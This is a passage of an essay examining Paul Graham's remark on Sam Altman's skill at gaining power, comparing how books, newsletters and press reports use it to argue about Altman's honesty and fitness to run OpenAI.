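The paraphrase adds a mechanism that the remark lacks. The mechanism isn't necessarily dishonest, since a founder who needs an investor and gets an introduction from Altman has received real help. Altman and Graham seem to disagree only about what to call what Altman does. Both names could be right, because a person can enjoy helping people and also notice that they respond when he contacts them.

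Some of the debt people owe Altman comes from the job Graham gave him. The president of YC hands out money, advice and introductions, so anyone competent in that position would end up with many grateful founders. Hagey's account fits Brian Chesky and Ron Conway, who rushed to Altman's side in November 2023, better than it fits the 700 employees who signed the letter, because many of them had shares to sell. It is also hard to tell gratitude from prudence, since people have good reasons to stay friendly with a powerful man whether or not he has helped them.

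The April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which thezvi quotes, has a less friendly example of what Altman's allies will do. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, left in 2024 and began building her own AI startup. Josh Kushner, a close ally of Altman, called her, praised her leadership and said he was "concerned about" her "reputation". This seemed to the reporters like a veiled threat. Kushner's representative said the account left out context, and Altman said he hadn't known about the call. That may well be true, and if so, the call is better evidence of how far Altman's friends will go unprompted than of Altman's own conduct.

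### Hao on the power of the company

Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI executives and employees for *Empire of AI*, according to The Nation (2025), though the company gave her little direct access. Her main idea is that the leading AI companies resemble colonial empires. In the prologue, which a bookseller published as *An Excerpt from Empire of AI* (Hao), she writes that they seize artists' and writers' work, the data of people who post online, and the land, energy and water for data centers. She says they also exploit cheap labor around the world and justify all this by the need to beat other empires.

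In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, Hao gives the example of workers in Kenya who helped build a content filter for OpenAI by reading some of the worst material on the internet, and who suffered psychological trauma from it. Another worker, Winnie, did tasks for a contractor that served the wider AI industry. She waited months for work and then worked 22 hours straight to feed her children.

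Graham doesn't appear in the excerpt. Wink's *Empire of AI*, a long set of reading notes on Hao's book, lists him and the investor Peter Thiel as Altman's primary mentors but doesn't list the remark. Neither source shows whether Hao quotes it somewhere in the book or, if she does, what she says about its context. The notes do record her judgment that Altman will tell you what you want to hear, which resembles Hagey's. Hao's is harsher, because telling people what they want to hear takes no effort, whereas Hagey at least credits Altman with delivering.

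Hao's argument depends very little on Altman's character. When Scientific American asked whether he had lied about OpenAI's abilities or believed his own marketing, she said it was "really hard to figure out" whether he believed in the quasi-religious ideas around advanced AI or just found them politically useful. Her objection holds either way, because if Altman resigned, his successor would inherit the data centers and the labor contracts, and Winnie would be no better off.

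Altman's talent matters more to Hao's account of how the industry got here. Wink quotes her as writing that "everything OpenAI did was the opposite of inevitable", and one Chinese researcher told her that nobody outside Silicon Valley could have raised a billion dollars without a clear purpose. If that is right, Altman's unusual skill at winning over rich people made a large difference. Wink asks whether someone else would have made the same push if OpenAI hadn't. Google had the money and the researchers, so someone might have. In that case, Altman's gift for power better explains who leads the industry than why it exists.

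Altman himself now warns about concentrated power. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), posted on OpenAI's site in April, presents a choice between a future in which a few hold power and one in which it is spread widely. Earlier that month, after someone threw an incendiary device at his house, he wrote that AI has a "ring of power" dynamic that makes people do crazy things, a reference to the corrupting ring in Tolkien's novels. He added that OpenAI wanted to be a stakeholder "but not to have all the power." A PC Gamer writer questioned why an unelected leader should be a stakeholder at all if the aim was to democratize the technology.

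Altman's fullest statement came in August 2026, when he told the podcaster David Senra that he feared a handful of companies or people would control AI and nobody else would have a say. "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," he said, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*. He also worries about AI escaping human control, but he thinks people frightened of this may give up too much liberty for safety and so cause the concentration of control he fears. Wheatley took this as a dig at Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants governments to be able to block dangerous systems.

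Hao and Altman therefore agree that a few companies could end up with too much power. Hao thinks OpenAI is doing the most to bring this about, while Altman thinks the danger comes from its rival's proposals. His argument has some merit, because a regulator of every AI model would also have a lot of power. But it also suits OpenAI, which would have to obey that regulator. As Wheatley points out, OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed, although it released two open-weight models in 2025.

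### Two newsletters that quote Graham

Nonzero uses Graham's words most directly against Altman's control of OpenAI. Its article, published in the fall of 2024, before either book, includes both the cannibals line and a slightly altered version of the remark. The writer explains that you become king of the cannibals by being extremely nice, letting the natives hand you more and more influence, and then dropping the act, at which point "you can eat them."

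Nonzero then applies this to Altman's politics. In May 2023 Altman encouraged Congress to regulate companies like his, and told a senator that he had no equity in OpenAI and did the work because he loved it. By the fall of 2024, OpenAI had opposed a California AI safety bill even after legislators weakened it enough for Anthropic to drop its initial opposition. OpenAI was also planning to become fully for-profit, and one report said Altman might receive about $10 billion in equity. Other critics focused on the money. Nonzero says they were "hating on the wrong part of Altman", and that the frightening thing was the skill Graham had described.

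The writer concludes that Altman is using his power to put AI on a dangerous course by speeding it up, citing a reported attempt to raise $5 trillion to $7 trillion for chips and energy and a pitch to the White House for data centers that would each use as much power as a city. The writer also notices that Altman's reasons varied with his audience. At the White House he cited competition with China, while in a blog post he argued that scarce AI would lead to wars and become a tool for the rich.

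Most of this argument doesn't depend on Graham's remark. Whether the world should build huge data centers quickly depends on the risks of AI, the climate and the alternatives. Graham's opinion is used only as evidence that Altman is likely to get his way, and it is reasonable evidence for that.

Nonzero's cannibal algorithm adds deceit, which Graham never mentioned. Hagey presents Altman's niceness as real help that people go on benefiting from, while Nonzero presents it as bait. An outsider can't easily tell the two apart until Altman's interests conflict with those of the people he has helped, so a record of favors to founders isn't enough to show which version is right.

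In *Is Sam Altman Playing Us?*, a mid-2025 Roca News article, Towey also quotes both lines but reaches a milder conclusion. He asks why Altman had made more than 40 podcast appearances in three years. He suggests that Altman may want people to like AI more, or to like him more while Elon Musk is calling him "Scam Altman". Or Altman may be, Towey writes, "just as boundlessly ambitious as Paul Graham said back in 2008."

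Graham didn't quite say that in 2008, when he was explaining why investors trusted a founder who could take care of himself. Towey also quotes Graham's 2009 list of founders, which supports the claim better because it mentions ambition. Towey introduces the remark with only "He later said", so a reader would not know that it came from an interview or that it appeared in a passage about Altman's student days. Nonzero gives the year and says that Graham was talking to a journalist, but it also leaves out the student days.

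### From a talent for power to unfitness for it

A reader who takes the remark as a warning about OpenAI also has to believe that Altman wants power for its own sake, that he gets it by deceiving people, and that he is therefore unfit to control advanced AI, none of which Graham says in the remark.

Skill and desire often go together, since people practice what they like. But evidence of desire has to come from Altman's choices, and the best evidence would be cases where power conflicted with something else he claimed to want. Plenty of evidence suggests general ambition. A former boyfriend told Hagey that in 2016, the year of the remark, Altman said he would run for office if Donald Trump won the election. "I think I can win," he said, in a passage that Towey quotes. In 2017 Altman had a team spend six months with focus groups on a platform for a run for governor of California. He dropped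 the idea, saying he was better suited to working on AI. He may have cared more about AI than about office, or he may have worked out that AI would make him more powerful than a governor.

Some of Altman's other choices suggest that he didn't only want power. Before he became OpenAI's chief executive, he promised Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever that he would resign if they both asked him to. All three men confirmed this to The New Yorker, and Brockman called the offer "purely altruistic". The board was alarmed when it found out, because its chief executive had in effect appointed a second, private board. In November 2023 Sutskever voted to remove Altman but Brockman stood by him, so the promise was never tested. Even so, a man who wanted only power would have had little reason to make it, unless he needed to do so to get the job.

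Nonzero suggests a motive that would explain both the ambition and the promise. In 2015 Altman wrote that the first superhuman AI would be very important and that regulation should ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He may have thought that he was one of the good guys and ought to build it first. The newsletter also raises the possibility that he exaggerated his fears of AI to get money out of Musk, but doesn't commit to it ("Who knows?"). So there is good evidence that Altman seeks power, but much weaker evidence that he seeks it for its own sake. That distinction may not reassure anyone, since people who want power for the good of humanity can be just as reluctant to give it up.

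Deceit needs more specific evidence: a false statement, some reason to think Altman knew it was false, and a gain in power that followed from it. The New Yorker's reporting, as thezvi excerpts it, supplies several candidates:

- In 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for advanced AI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. Asked for evidence, he said, "I've heard things." He promised one official that he would follow up, and never did. He says he doesn't recall describing China's efforts in exactly that way.
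- Amodei, then at OpenAI, discovered that a deal with Microsoft would let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with another lab, which undercut a safety commitment he had insisted on. Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he doesn't remember this.
- In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on the control of very advanced AI. Four people who worked on or closely with the team said it got between one and two percent. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, called the pledge "a pretty effective retention tool."

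According to Wink, Hao also writes in her book that Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund without fully disclosing this to the board. She reports that two former colleagues, one of them Amodei, described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse", as Fortune (2025) noted.

Altman could have misremembered a contract, and companies often break promises about resources that they made in good faith. The New Yorker's reporters wrote that neither Sutskever's memos nor Amodei's contained a smoking gun. thezvi thinks that, taken together, the incidents still show a clear pattern. Combining them is fair if they are independent, but Sutskever was collecting material to show why Altman shouldn't run the company, and anyone who searches years of a busy executive's messages with that aim will find something. Amodei now runs OpenAI's chief rival. But the two men were never close friends and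 reached similar conclusions, and other people have made similar complaints. thezvi also doesn't believe every charge against Altman, since he finds Altman's account of the break with Musk more accurate than Musk's.

The evidence that Altman has misled people is therefore fairly strong, though nearly every instance is contested. There is weaker evidence that he became powerful by doing so. Graham made him president of YC in 2014, before any of these incidents, and the favors Hagey describes explain much of his influence without any lying. Deceit may later have helped him keep staff and money at OpenAI.

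Calling Altman unfit to run OpenAI requires a standard for the job. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Marcus asks whether anyone would want Altman to decide "unilaterally" whether to release a model that could enable a massive bioweapon or cyberattack. Marcus wouldn't, and he wants outside review of such decisions. Altman's reported dishonesty strengthens the case against him, because reviewers have to rely on what the company tells them. But most people probably wouldn't want a scrupulously honest chief executive to make that decision alone either. To show that Altman in particular is unfit, critics would have to compare him with his possible replacements, which they seldom do.

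Critics can also argue that if Altman is extremely good at becoming powerful, a board will find it hard to restrain him, even if he is honest and means well. A technology executive who had worked with Altman told The New Yorker that his persuasiveness was like "Jedi mind tricks", and that watching him during the board crisis was like watching an AI break out of its box. This argument is the critics' best use of the remark because it relies only on what Graham said. It supports stronger checks on Altman but doesn't by itself show that he should go.

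The checks have not obviously become stronger. Olson (2026) writes in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* that a nonprofit board still controls OpenAI, but that the board's new members are pressing for investor returns and there is "little chance of another dramatic termination". Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit has owned 26 percent of the company, and all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board.

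Altman answers that he has already learned to work within limits. In September 2026 he told Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, that having to "govern" YC's startups rather than "rule" them had taught him a very important lesson for OpenAI. Sataua reports that governments, investors and competitors all put pressure on him there. Altman said that if safety required OpenAI to slow down, he would tell investors the decision was "extremely against your financial interest right now" and make it anyway. "This is, like, not a hard decision," he said. On September 16, Constantin (2026) reported in *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says* that Altman considered fears about AI power justified and thought safety should not depend on what rivals do.

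The comparison with YC is less reassuring than Altman makes it sound. He couldn't give orders to YC's startups, but he can give them at OpenAI, where he is chief executive. OpenAI's directors are more like YC's president, because they have to govern a company that somebody else runs. They had the legal power to dismiss him, which YC's president never had over a founder, but when they used it in 2023 they couldn't keep him out. His promise to put safety ahead of investors is a better reply to his critics, because it says what he would do with his power and people could one day check whether he had kept it, though it still leaves the decision with him.
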